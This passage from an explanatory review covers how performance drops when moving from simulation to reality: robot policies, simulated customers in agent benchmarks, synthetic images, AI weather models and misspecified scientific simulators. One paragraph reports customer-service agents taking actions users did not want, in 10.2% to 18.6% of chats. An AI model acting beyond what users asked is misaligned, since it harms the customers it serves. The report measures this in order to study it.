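Hickok attributes the low success on the real bin tasks largely to this difference in weight. That is plausible, but he does not report testing it by repeating the simulation with a lighter bin. The bin also cannot explain the whole loss. Across all five policies, there were 126 successes in simulation and 79 in reality, and the bin tasks account for only 24 of the 47 lost. Of the other 23, 21 come from placing objects next to one another and moving them in a given direction. Sizes also differed, with many of the larger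 objects simulated at only 70% to 90% of their real size.

The objects also varied in familiarity. A third of the arrangements used objects from the training data, a third used new objects of a familiar class, such as a different bowl, and a third used objects from entirely new classes. Across the five policies, the success rates for these groups were 75%, 60% and 33% in simulation, and 48%, 37% and 20% on the real arm. The real rate was between 60% and 64% of the simulated rate in each group, so moving to the real arm reduced success by about the same proportion whether or not the objects were familiar, and this loss added to the one from unfamiliar objects.

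The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real arm. An uninformative simulator would produce an exact match with probability 1 in 120, so this is fairly good evidence that the simulated scores are informative about real performance. It is weaker evidence for the exact order. With 45 attempts, a real success rate of 53% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. On the real arm, only three successes separate GR00T from π0.5, and only one separates π0.5 from MolmoAct2. When Hickok gave partial credit for the four-object bin task, two policies with adjacent ranks changed places.

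Hickok recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, which fits his results for these five policies but is not a general rule. If the simulated bin had been lighter than the real one, the simulation might have underestimated real success. The success rates also leave out time. The agent's real attempts took a median of 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5, because the arm stood still while the language model worked. These pauses did not count toward the agent's time limit, but they could cause failures in tasks where objects keep moving, such as catching a ball before it rolls off the table.

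An earlier comparison in the same paper shows why the weights must be identical. Hickok trained one GR00T policy on real demonstrations and tested it on the real arm, where it succeeded 61% of the time. A second policy, trained on simulated demonstrations and tested in simulation, succeeded 45% of the time. The second policy had only half as much training data, so these results don't show that reality was easier.

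### Other policies trained only in simulation

Li and colleagues also tested policies trained on AffordSim data on a real Franka FR3 arm, without any real training examples. They made ten attempts at each of four tasks. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 25% of its attempts.

| Task | π0.5 in simulation | π0.5 on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 93% | 4 of 10 |
| Put a cup on a shelf | 61% | 2 of 10 |
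| Pour from a scoop into a bowl | 67% | 3 of 10 |
| Hang a red mug on a rack | 34% | 1 of 10 |

The difference averages 39 points, but the simulated and real tests almost certainly used policies with different weights, so it does not strictly measure how much performance a policy loses in the move. Li and colleagues trained the policies for the simulated tests with a fixed background. For the real tests, they varied the background in training and used images reconstructed from photos of the actual workspace. The real policies still did much worse, even though they had trained on views of the room in which they would work. As in SO-101 Bench, the average scores ranked all five policies in the same order in both settings. Behavioural cloning came last in both and never succeeded on the real arm.

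The small number of attempts makes all these rates imprecise. One success in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 2% to 40%. Across the four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 10 of 40 attempts, which puts its average rate on these tasks between about 14% and 40%.

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, obtained a similar result with a different kind of policy, a world-action model, which predicts future camera images together with the robot's actions. They started from a model pretrained on video and trained it on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks. On a real arm, it lifted a banana and a brick in five of ten attempts each, and it opened a drawer and put a strawberry in a bowl in two of ten each. Its overall success rate was 35%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 50%.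 The paper describes this as an early result and reports no success rate in simulation, so it is unknown how much performance dropped on the real arm.

Success rates this low are not inevitable. MolmoBot, another policy trained without real demonstrations, reached 79.2% on real pick-and-place tasks. Even with low success rates, simulation can still be a reasonable choice when the alternative is a handful of real examples. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller type of policy on real demonstrations of the same four tasks, and it succeeded in 5% of attempts with ten demonstrations per task and 25% with fifty. The world-action model had only four more successes in 40 attempts than the policy trained on fifty demonstrations per task. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the two policies differ in design as well as in training data.

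## How is the gap between simulation and reality narrowed?

The right remedy depends on how the simulation differs from reality. A robot might drop a hammer because the simulator had the wrong friction, or miss it because real images look different from simulated ones. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish methods that reduce the reality gap from methods that train the policy to work despite it. They recommend reducing the gap first. One simple way is to make the robot move slowly, so that delays and small errors in the simulated physics matter less.

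### Tuning the simulator to measurements

Engineers can reduce errors in the dynamics by measuring the real robot, which they call system identification. They send a series of commands to the robot and record its motion, run the same commands in the simulator, and adjust the simulator's parameters until the two motions agree. *Physical AI* writes this as a problem of Bayesian inference:

p(ξ given data) ∝ p(data given ξ) × p(ξ)

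Here ξ is the list of parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. The prior p(ξ) represents what the engineers knew about them beforehand, for example from datasheets, and p(data given ξ) is the probability of the recorded motions if the parameters are ξ.

The recordings have to include events that reveal the value being measured. In the earlier example, two fingers pressing with force N hold a hammer weighing 4.9 newtons if 2 × μ × N is at least 4.9. If the gripper presses with 10 newtons and the hammer stays put, the engineers learn only that μ is at least 0.245. To find μ, they have to loosen the grip until the hammer slips. If that happens at 6.1 newtons, μ is about 0.4. A robot that works well rarely lets things slip, so recordings of its normal operation are poorly suited to measuring μ.

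A robot's feedback control can also hide its parameters. Benjamin Recht, who led the replication of ImageNet, explains why in *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post for his graduate seminar. Let x be a joint's distance from its intended position and u the motor command. At each step,

new x = a × x + b × u, with u = k × x

so the recordings reveal only the sum a + bk. Suppose k is −0.5. A robot with a = 1 and b = 1 and a robot with a = 1.2 and b = 1.4 both halve the error at every step, and no amount of data would distinguish them. If a new controller then uses k = −1.8, the error shrinks by 20% per step on the first robot and grows by 32% per step on the second.

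Running the robot with a second value of k, or adding a test signal to the commands, would separate these two cases, so Recht's conclusion that nobody can identify the parameters of a robot under feedback control is too strong. But manufacturers often restrict access to this layer of control, and engineers leave it on for safety.

No choice of parameters helps if the simulator lacks a mechanism altogether, such as a gripper pad that gives way. Engineers can then train a network to correct the simulator. A method called ASAP did this for a humanoid robot:

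1. Train a policy in simulation to follow a set of whole-body movements.
2. Run it on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Train a network that adjusts each action inside the simulator, so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did.
4. Train the policy further in the corrected simulator.

According to *Physical AI*, the robot then followed agile movements more accurately than with system identification or domain randomisation. But the corrected simulator is itself fitted to recorded motions, so matching them closely is evidence only about similar motions. For example, the network may have compensated for a badly calibrated sensor, and the correction may then be wrong at another speed or with a heavier load. *Physical AI* recommends testing the correction under conditions that the engineers did not use to fit it.

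### Domain randomisation

Measurement always leaves some uncertainty, and some properties differ from one room to the next. In domain randomisation, the training program draws new parameters for the simulated attempts and looks for the policy with the best average result:

maximise over π: E J(π; ξ), for ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Developers can use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings while a policy trains. They can randomise colours and lighting to address the perception gap, and masses, friction and delays to address the dynamics gap. They hope that the real world will then be one more sample from the training distribution. Tobin and colleagues published an influential early version of this method in 2017.

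In 2019 OpenAI used the method to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Training took months. It began with narrow ranges, and the program widened each one when the policy performed well enough. In ten trials on the real hand, the policy succeeded six times on cubes that needed 15 face rotations and twice on the hardest cubes, which need 26. It had help from sensors inside the cube and from a conventional program that chose which faces to turn.

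The method also makes policies cautious. Suppose the simulator draws μ from 0.2 to 0.8 and the policy cannot observe the value. To hold the hammer every time, it must press with 4.9/(2 × 0.2), or about 12 newtons. That is four times the force it needs when μ is 0.8, and pressing that hard could crush a paper cup. Rapid motor adaptation avoids some of this excess force. During training, an encoder turns the simulator's true parameters into a short code that the policy can use. A second network learns to estimate the code from recent observations and actions, which are also available on a real robot. Such a policy could start with a light grip and tighten it when the object begins to slip.

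Developers also have to choose the distribution p(ξ), and Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would be. Wide ranges are not enough to guarantee good performance in real rooms. Suppose ten parameters matter, and the simulator draws each one independently and uniformly from a range five times as wide as the range found in real rooms. The simulator's ranges include all the real values, so the overlap condition holds, but only about one draw in ten million (5¹⁰) is realistic in all ten parameters. The density ratio is therefore also about ten million, and the bound based on it is too loose to be useful. If randomisation works in such a case, that is because the policy generalises from unrealistic draws to realistic ones.

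Drawing simulator parameters independently can also miss dangerous combinations. Recht describes a result from control theory in which engineers who consider only independent errors would judge an unstable system stable. Randomisation cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. For example, if every simulated towel is a rigid sheet, varying its friction will not teach a policy to fold towels.

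### MolmoBot

In March 2026, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported using large-scale randomisation to train MolmoBot, a vision-language-action model that learned to control robots from simulated demonstrations alone (*MolmoB0T*, 2026). Scripted planners with access to the exact position of every object produced 1.7 million demonstrations, or about 5,700 hours of robot experience. The demonstrations covered more than 94,000 indoor environments and 11,000 objects to pick up. The researchers put the cost at one to two cents per demonstration.

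They randomised the number, position and colour of the lights, the surface textures, and the cameras' positions and fields of view. They also randomised the friction and inertia of objects, the damping in the joints, the arm's starting pose, and the wording of the instructions. During training, they blurred and recoloured the images. To give the policy practice in recovering from mistakes, they added noise to the planners' movements and kept demonstrations in which the arm dropped an object and tried again.

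MolmoBot used no data from real robots, but it started from a model pretrained on real images and text. The researchers froze the part of that model that processes images so that it would not adapt to the simulator's appearance.

They tested it on a real Franka FR3 arm in four rooms, with ten pick-and-place tasks per room and three attempts at each task, and compared it with a version of π0.5 trained on real robot data.

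| Room | MolmoBot | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Workroom | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Bedroom | 26 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Office | 21 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| All | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 47 of 120 (39.2%) |

This is much better than the 25% to 35% that the simulation-trained policies in the previous section achieved. The lead over π0.5 is harder to interpret, because 42 of the 48 additional successes came from the workroom and the bedroom. π0.5 had been fine-tuned on recordings in which the external camera usually looked over the robot's shoulder. In the kitchen, where the camera had a similar view, the two policies performed almost equally well. Part of MolmoBot's advantage elsewhere may therefore be that it had trained with randomly placed cameras, while the camera positions were out-of-distribution for π0.5. That is a benefit of randomisation, but it does not mean that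 simulated demonstrations are generally better than real ones.

The researchers also trained a network with the same design as π0, an older policy, on their simulated data. It succeeded in 56 of 120 attempts, compared with 11 for π0 trained on real data. The network's design therefore can't explain the difference, but the difference may not be due to simulation alone, because the simulated data focused on the kind of task in the test and π0's data were more general.

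MolmoBot did much worse at opening doors. A version trained only for that task succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts, but on a real mobile robot it grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two. Hardware faults occurred in five of the nine, including both successes, so these results are a poor estimate of the true success rate. Some of the failures were probably due to the training data. Two of the three doors had the handle on the right, which was uncommon in the simulated doors, and the robot grasped those handles in only one of six attempts. It grasped the third door's handle every time.

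Performance also drops in the opposite direction, from reality to simulation. In the MolmoBot team's simulator, π0.5 averaged 10.0% and MolmoBot averaged 64.1%, because the simulator was an unfamiliar distribution for π0.5. Training π0.5 briefly on the simulated data raised its average to 36.0%.

We cannot subtract these figures from the real ones to get a performance gap, because the tests were different. The simulated average covers seven tests, four of which only required picking an object up, while every real task on the Franka arm was pick-and-place. The objects and cameras also differed. Pick-and-place attempts had a limit of 40 seconds in simulation and about 60 on the real arm. In simulation, a program counted an attempt as a success if the object was in the right place at any moment, whereas on the real arm the object had to stay there for a reasonable time. MolmoBot scored 66.4%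 on the most similar simulated test, putting an object into a container, and 79.2% on the real arm. Comparing those two scores directly would suggest that it works better in reality than in its own simulator.

Further experiments cast some doubt on the idea that variety was the main reason for the transfer. The researchers trained a version of MolmoBot only to pick up objects, on various datasets of up to 50,000 demonstrations, and tested each policy in 30 real attempts. Success rose with the number of demonstrations. Training on more kinds of object helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real arm, and more environments made little difference in either setting. The pretrained image model may already have supplied the visual variety. The researchers also compared a policy that output a target position for each joint with one that output a change from the current position. The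 one with target positions did much better on the real arm, but the two did about equally well in simulation, so held-out simulated episodes would not have shown the developers which to choose.

### Rebuilding a real scene

Randomisation prepares a policy for many possible rooms. If developers know where the robot will work, they can copy that room instead. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot:

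1. They photographed the room with a smartphone and used printed checkerboards to establish the scale.
2. Software turned the photos into a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, known as Gaussians. These look realistic from new angles, but they are not solid, so a robot cannot touch them.
3. An AI agent built a second copy from solid surfaces and compared it with the first from the same viewpoints. It also set masses, friction and hinges, and checked them by opening a simulated cabinet and dropping objects.
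4. During training, the solid copy provided the physics and the blobs provided the background of the camera images.

The reconstruction addresses the perception gap and errors in geometry. It took a little over seven hours and cost about $23, including scanning seven objects separately. Around the table and cabinet, the copy's surfaces were on average 5.5 cm from those in a laser scan.

Realistic images seemed to help most with grasping. After training on 100 simulated demonstrations with ordinary computer graphics, the real robot picked up a banana in 3 of 20 attempts. With images rendered from the blobs, it did so in 10 of 20. It completed the whole task, which also included walking to the table and putting the banana in a basket, in 7 attempts instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

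People recorded 15 demonstrations per task by steering the simulated robot, and the researchers generated 4,800 more from these. Their program adapted the movements to new positions of the robot and objects, ran them in the simulator, and kept the successful ones. The table gives results for one pretrained policy fine-tuned on different data, with 20 real-world attempts at each of three tasks.

| Training data per task | Success on the real robot |
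|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 28 of 60 (46.7%) |
| 100 simulated | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |
| 800 simulated | 40 of 60 (66.7%) |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 28 of 60 (46.7%) |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |

A simulated demonstration from this room was about as useful for training as a real one, and the policy trained on simulated data did better because simulation could supply eight times as many. When the researchers moved the robot's starting point and the objects, the policy trained on simulated data succeeded in 69% of 100 attempts and the one trained on real data in 23%. Only the simulated data had included those new positions, so this advantage came mainly from coverage.

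*Zero-HLM* used only simulated demonstrations, and its title describes the learning as "without Real Robot Data". However, the developers photographed the room and recorded the real robot to calibrate its camera. *Physical AI* recommends that papers claiming zero-shot transfer report such uses of real data.

A simulated copy of a scene can also have accurate shapes but may not allow the task to be done. In the Video2World benchmark, AI agents rebuild a simulated scene from a video, and another program checks whether the task in the video can be done there. GPT-6 Astra recovered the objects' shapes more accurately than any other agent, but the task could be done in only 10.7% of cases. The best agent reached 25.5%, and reconstructions made with human help reached 58.8%.

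### Training on simulated and real data together

Developers who have some real demonstrations can add them to the simulated ones and minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

minimise over f: α × R_real(f) + (1 − α) × R_sim(f)

Real data contain the true appearance and physics, so in principle they can help with any part of the gap. One study in *Physical AI* found that adding simulated data to real data improved real-world performance by 38% on average. In another study, on pushing objects on a table, simulated data raised success by a factor of two to seven when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew.

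The best policies in the pushing study could still distinguish simulated images from real ones. Domain-adversarial training is meant to remove this ability, but the hammer example suggests why the ability can be useful. If the right grip force is 3.1 newtons in the simulator and 6.1 in reality, a policy that cannot distinguish the two settings has to use the same force in both.

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, adding 100 real demonstrations to 800 simulated ones lowered success from 40 to 32 of 60 attempts. That drop could be due to chance, but a smaller experiment suggests a cause. The researchers recorded 25 real demonstrations with a banana in the lower part of a table and generated 25 simulated ones with it in the upper part. They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated camera images with real ones.

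| Training data | Banana in upper part | Banana in lower part |
|---|---|---|
| 25 real (lower part) | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 25 simulated (upper part) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Both, with real images throughout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The last two rows use the same actions, so Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the images. With only five attempts per cell, the evidence is weak. The substitution also changed more than the appearance, because they adjusted the positions of the real objects by hand to make the simulated movements work on the real robot. The new images may therefore have matched the movements better.

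This result appears to conflict with the pushing study, where reducing physics errors mattered more than making the images realistic. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a pushed object's path depends on friction throughout the push, while picking up a banana depends mostly on seeing where it is.

### Is a more detailed simulator better?

Recht says it is "not remotely the case" that simulators should be as detailed as possible. His example is a paper on self-driving cars in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion, updated infrequently, worked as well as a more accurate one. A complicated system often behaves simply when the controller can observe and influence only a few things about it. Detail also takes computing time that developers could spend on more varied training.

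Yet a small error can matter a great deal, because two systems that behave almost identically on their own may behave very differently under feedback control. Recht concludes that a model must be "perfect in exactly the right places", and that developers usually cannot know those places in advance. Research that Aljalbout and colleagues review supports the claim that it matters where a model is accurate. Models that were most accurate near successful behaviour gave better control than models that were equally accurate everywhere. In another study, choosing a simulator's parameters for the quality of the resulting control worked better than choosing the most probable ones.

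Developers often find out where a simulator needs correcting by watching robots fail. *Physical AI* describes robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site they grip the handle correctly but get stuck as they pull. The drawer opens easily in a simulated copy of the kitchen, so the engineers suspect that the simulated drawer is inaccurate. They measure the force on the real drawer and find a soft-close damper and a catch. They add both to the simulator, randomise their strength around the measured values, retrain the policy, and test it on other drawers at that site and elsewhere. Recht is uneasy about relying on such repairs, because each one follows a failure on a real robot, and some failures are more damaging than this one.

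## Does the same loss appear with simulated users, synthetic images and scientific data?

Developers of software agents also rely on simulation, often of people. Testing a customer-service agent takes thousands of conversations, so a second language model usually plays the customer. τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, covers an airline and an online shop. In each task, the simulated customer has a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent chats with the customer and can look up and change database records, but it must follow the company's rules. It passes if the database ends up in the right state.

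### Replacing simulated customers with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer instead. The participants received the same instructions for the same 165 tasks and chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

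The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when the customers were people. It completed more when most of the general-purpose models played the customers, up to 77.8%. The tasks and the agent were the same throughout, so apart from chance, the difference must come from the customers. Zhou and colleagues compared the customers' style, how they gave information, how they expressed doubt or asked for clarification, and how they reacted when something went wrong. The table gives some of the larger differences.

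| Customer's messages | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, email addresses and the like, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Express doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Propose another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

People also used more accusatory language than the simulated customers, who tended to apologise and suggest something else. (The researchers counted words and phrases over whole conversations, so the last row includes changes of approach that did not follow an error.)

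In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. A person playing the customer gave details in fragments, only when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and needed three. Each extra turn is another chance for the agent to misunderstand something. If the agent had a 97% chance of handling each turn correctly, it would get through three turns without a mistake 91% of the time, but through eight only 78% of the time. If simulated customers are never vague or impatient, the test also doesn't show whether the agent can deal with customers who are.

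This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary cooperation on its own. Other results confirm that the choice of simulated customer matters. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop's tasks differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the customer.

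Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Averaging these scores within each of the four respects gives four of the index's six components. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the model match its rates with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the model's ratings of the conversations with people's ratings. The index is the average of all six.

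The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the human groups with one another. But a simulator's score is a poor guide to the accuracy of the success rate it produces. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o 71.2, yet the agent's success rates with GPT-5.1 differed from those with people by 17.2 points on average, and with GPT-4o by 9.6. The human groups differed by 8.1 points. So an unnaturally polite simulated customer can still produce a fairly accurate success rate, perhaps because some of its faults make the agent's task easier and others make it harder.

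Asking a model to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

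τ-bench's automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded also had faults. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Their judgements are not necessarily more accurate than the check, because a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record. They were also playing a role, so the study may understate how impatient someone would be if their refund were really missing.

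### Simulated software and the case of office work

The software around an agent can also differ from its simulated version. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, divide this gap as roboticists do, into observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Real users make typing errors and write in many languages. Real systems offer dozens of tools with similar names, and a request may time out or return half an answer. Developers may also forget to include the cost and delay of each action in the reward.

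One study gave AI agents the same requests in different languages. GPT-5's error rate in calling software tools was 13.5% in English and 28.5% in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software expected English. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so the loss does not simply reflect how common a language is in the training data.

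Developers can reproduce many of the conditions of software work in training because they can run the actual software there. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argues that this is why AI has progressed so quickly in programming and mathematics. A Python program follows the same rules in training as in use, and the proof language Lean lets a computer check a mathematical argument. Most other office work involves clients, colleagues and events outside the computer, which nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore doubts that agents will overrun law, finance or architecture in 2027 as he says they overran software engineering in 2026.

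In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of simulated office tasks, a model receives a document describing a task and produces another document. The best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year. But a benchmark like this leaves out finding the client, learning what they want and dealing with their reaction.

One objection is that simulated people can improve. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used real conversations, including those collected by Zhou and colleagues, to develop instructions for more varied simulated customers. A program generated personas, such as a distracted commuter, and a classifier scored how closely the resulting conversations resembled human ones. The program then revised the instructions and repeated the process. Human judges took these customers for people 80.4% of the time, about as often as they recognized real people as human.

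The researchers trained one agent partly on conversations with the new customers and another only on conversations with the standard ones. In 239 chats with 36 live participants, the first agent completed 36.4% of its tasks and the second 29.5%. The first took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the second. This is evidence that better simulation can help with real people, but with roughly 120 chats per agent, the seven-point difference in success could easily be due to chance. The method also requires real conversations as a starting point, which are harder to collect for a merger negotiation than for a purifier return.

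Lee's own example raises another difficulty for his argument. Programmers also deal with vague requests and changing requirements, yet coding agents transformed their profession. Programmers kept the work that involves other people and handed the rest to the agents. The same could happen in a law firm without anyone simulating a client.

### Synthetic images

A simulator for training images is easier to build because it does not have to react to anything. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes the usual method, in which artists or scanners supply three-dimensional objects and a program adds materials and light and computes what a camera would see. Because the program computes each pixel from a known object, the labels are exact and need no manual work. A text-to-image generator needs no three-dimensional objects, but its labels are less reliable because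 the image may omit something in the description.

*Playing for Data* (Richter et al., 2016), an early study of driving scenes, used 25,000 images from a commercial video game. The researchers intercepted the game's instructions to the graphics card, which let them label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on in a few seconds per image. Labelling a real photo by hand took an hour or more. A network trained only on the game images did much worse on real street photos than one trained on real photos. But a network trained on the game images plus a third of the real photos did better than one trained on all the real photos alone.

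Mixing real photos with rendered images works because the real photos show how streets look and the rendered images can show things that are rare in the photos. Liu and David cite a study in which researchers used a driving simulator to produce images of fire hydrants and crosswalks. Adding these to a small set of real photos improved detection in other real photos.

Rendered images can be enough for the labelled part of training when the label depends on shape rather than surface detail. *FoundationStereo*, a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, describes a network that estimates distances from a pair of cameras. They trained the network on about a million rendered image pairs, and it worked well on real scenes without further training, though it also used features from another model that had learned from real photos. The rendered scenes provided more accurate labels than real ones would have,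 because exact distances are easy to compute in a rendered scene and hard to measure in a real one. Appearance matters more in other tasks, such as the banana-picking test by Yang and colleagues, where more realistic images helped the robot.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The worst storms are rare, so synthetic examples would be an obvious addition to a weather model's training data. A model may not need them if it can learn to predict violent storms from milder ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing the strongest storms from the training data.

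Their data came from ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather. Weather stations, ships and satellites do not measure every variable everywhere, so a reanalysis fills the gaps with a physical model. It repeatedly simulates the atmosphere a short time ahead and adjusts the result to fit the available observations. ERA5 therefore has a complete map of the weather for every hour from 1940 onwards, but a neural network trained on it learns from data that are partly observed and partly simulated.

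FourCastNet, the network in the study, predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as input for the next six hours. Sun and colleagues trained it on five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

1. all the data;
2. all except the times when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
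3. all except a random quarter, with the strong cyclones kept;
4. all except the times with strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
5. all except the times with strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, with different random starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Category 5 meant a central pressure below 970 hPa, and lower central pressure indicates a stronger storm.

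The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather as accurately as the others. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, since a storm's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it. But they could not predict the storms' strength. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all pressure forecasts by the networks trained on all the data fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast by the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hPa, which would be a Category 3 storm. When these networks started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. The networks trained without a random quarter of the data did well, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

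A standard accuracy score would not have revealed this failure. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, so even a large error in them hardly changes a global average.

But the networks could learn from strong tropical cyclones in other regions. Networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Results in the North Atlantic were similar. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their central pressure is often just as low. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms outside the tropics, so the same low pressure comes with different winds.

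*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in rainfall. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm, but two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained many similar storms with as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers concluded that the models had learned from those storms, and found no evidence that they had learned from weaker ones. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone study's, because the researchers did not retrain the models from scratch without the similar storms.

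Whether a storm is out-of-distribution therefore depends on what we compare it with. The Dubai storm had no precedent in Dubai, but it was not unusual among storms of its type. The overlap that the density ratio requires was missing for the full input, which includes the location, but not for the features that determined the rain.

Newer weather models do better than FourCastNet. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them with the leading physics-based forecast on cyclones in 2025. The better one, FGN, gave a higher probability than the physics-based forecast to the storm's actual location for about 90% of 41 storms. Both AI models still underestimated the strongest winds. They were trained first on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and then on more accurate data, but their predicted winds remained closer to ERA5's. So an error in the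 physical model behind the training data can carry over to the forecasts, just as a wrong friction coefficient in a simulator can affect a robot trained in it.

Better records of past storms seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were about as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. None of these comparisons repeats the deletion experiment, so they do not show whether newer models can predict a storm stronger than any they trained on.

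### Confident answers from a wrong simulator

A wrong forecast becomes obvious within days, but an error can go unnoticed when scientists use a simulator to estimate quantities they can never observe directly. They look for the parameter values that make the simulator's output resemble their data. If the simulator is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match reality at any parameter values, more data can make the estimate more certain without making it more accurate.

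Suppose epidemiologists want to estimate the probability θ that a contact of an infected person catches the disease. In their simulator, every infection appears in the records. In reality, testing misses one infection in five, so if the true θ is 25%, the records will show infections in 20% of contacts. With 100 contacts and 20 recorded infections, the 95% interval for θ runs from about 12% to 28%, which includes the true value. With 10,000 contacts and 2,000 recorded infections, the interval narrows to between 19.2% and 20.8% and excludes the true value.

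Bayes' theorem shows how quickly this false certainty grows. If both values seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of 20% over 25% after n contacts are

(0.20/0.25)^(0.2n) × (0.80/0.75)^(0.8n) ≈ exp(0.007n)

After 100 contacts, the odds are 2 to 1 for the wrong value. After 10,000, they are about 10³⁰ to 1. In general, the estimate settles on

θ* = the θ that minimises KL(P_real, P_sim given θ)

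where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which the logarithm of the data's real probability exceeds the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives them. This is the setting at which the simulator best imitates the data. It equals the true value if the simulator is correct, but otherwise it need not.

The usual check would not catch the mistake. To check their method, the epidemiologists could choose values of θ, simulate records for each, and count how often their 95% intervals contain the chosen value. About 95% of the intervals would, because the simulated records have no missed infections. This tests the method only inside the simulator, as held-out simulated episodes do for a robot. Comparing simulated with real records would not reveal the mistake either, because a simulator with θ set to 20% reproduces the recorded share exactly.

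Other faults are easier to see. For example, if infections cluster in households, the real counts will vary more than the simulated ones. But many scientists now train a neural network on simulated data to estimate the parameters directly, and such a network can give a narrow interval even for data unlike its training data. Its low error on held-out simulations doesn't show how accurate it is on those data.

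The epidemiologists could add the share r of infections that testing detects to the simulator as a second unknown parameter. The records then determine only the product θ × r, which is 20%. If r could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, θ could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, however many contacts they record. To narrow this range, they need a different kind of data, such as blood tests on a random sample of the contacts. If these show that r is 80%, θ is 0.20/0.80, or 25%.

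## Can performance on a new distribution be predicted before deployment?

Before hospital B starts using hospital A's classifier, B's managers may want to know how accurate it will be on their patients, whether a particular X-ray is too unusual for it, and whether a competing classifier would do better. A method that works well for one of these questions can be useless for the others. Ideally, answering them would require no new labels, because B has plenty of X-rays but a radiologist would have to spend time labeling each one.

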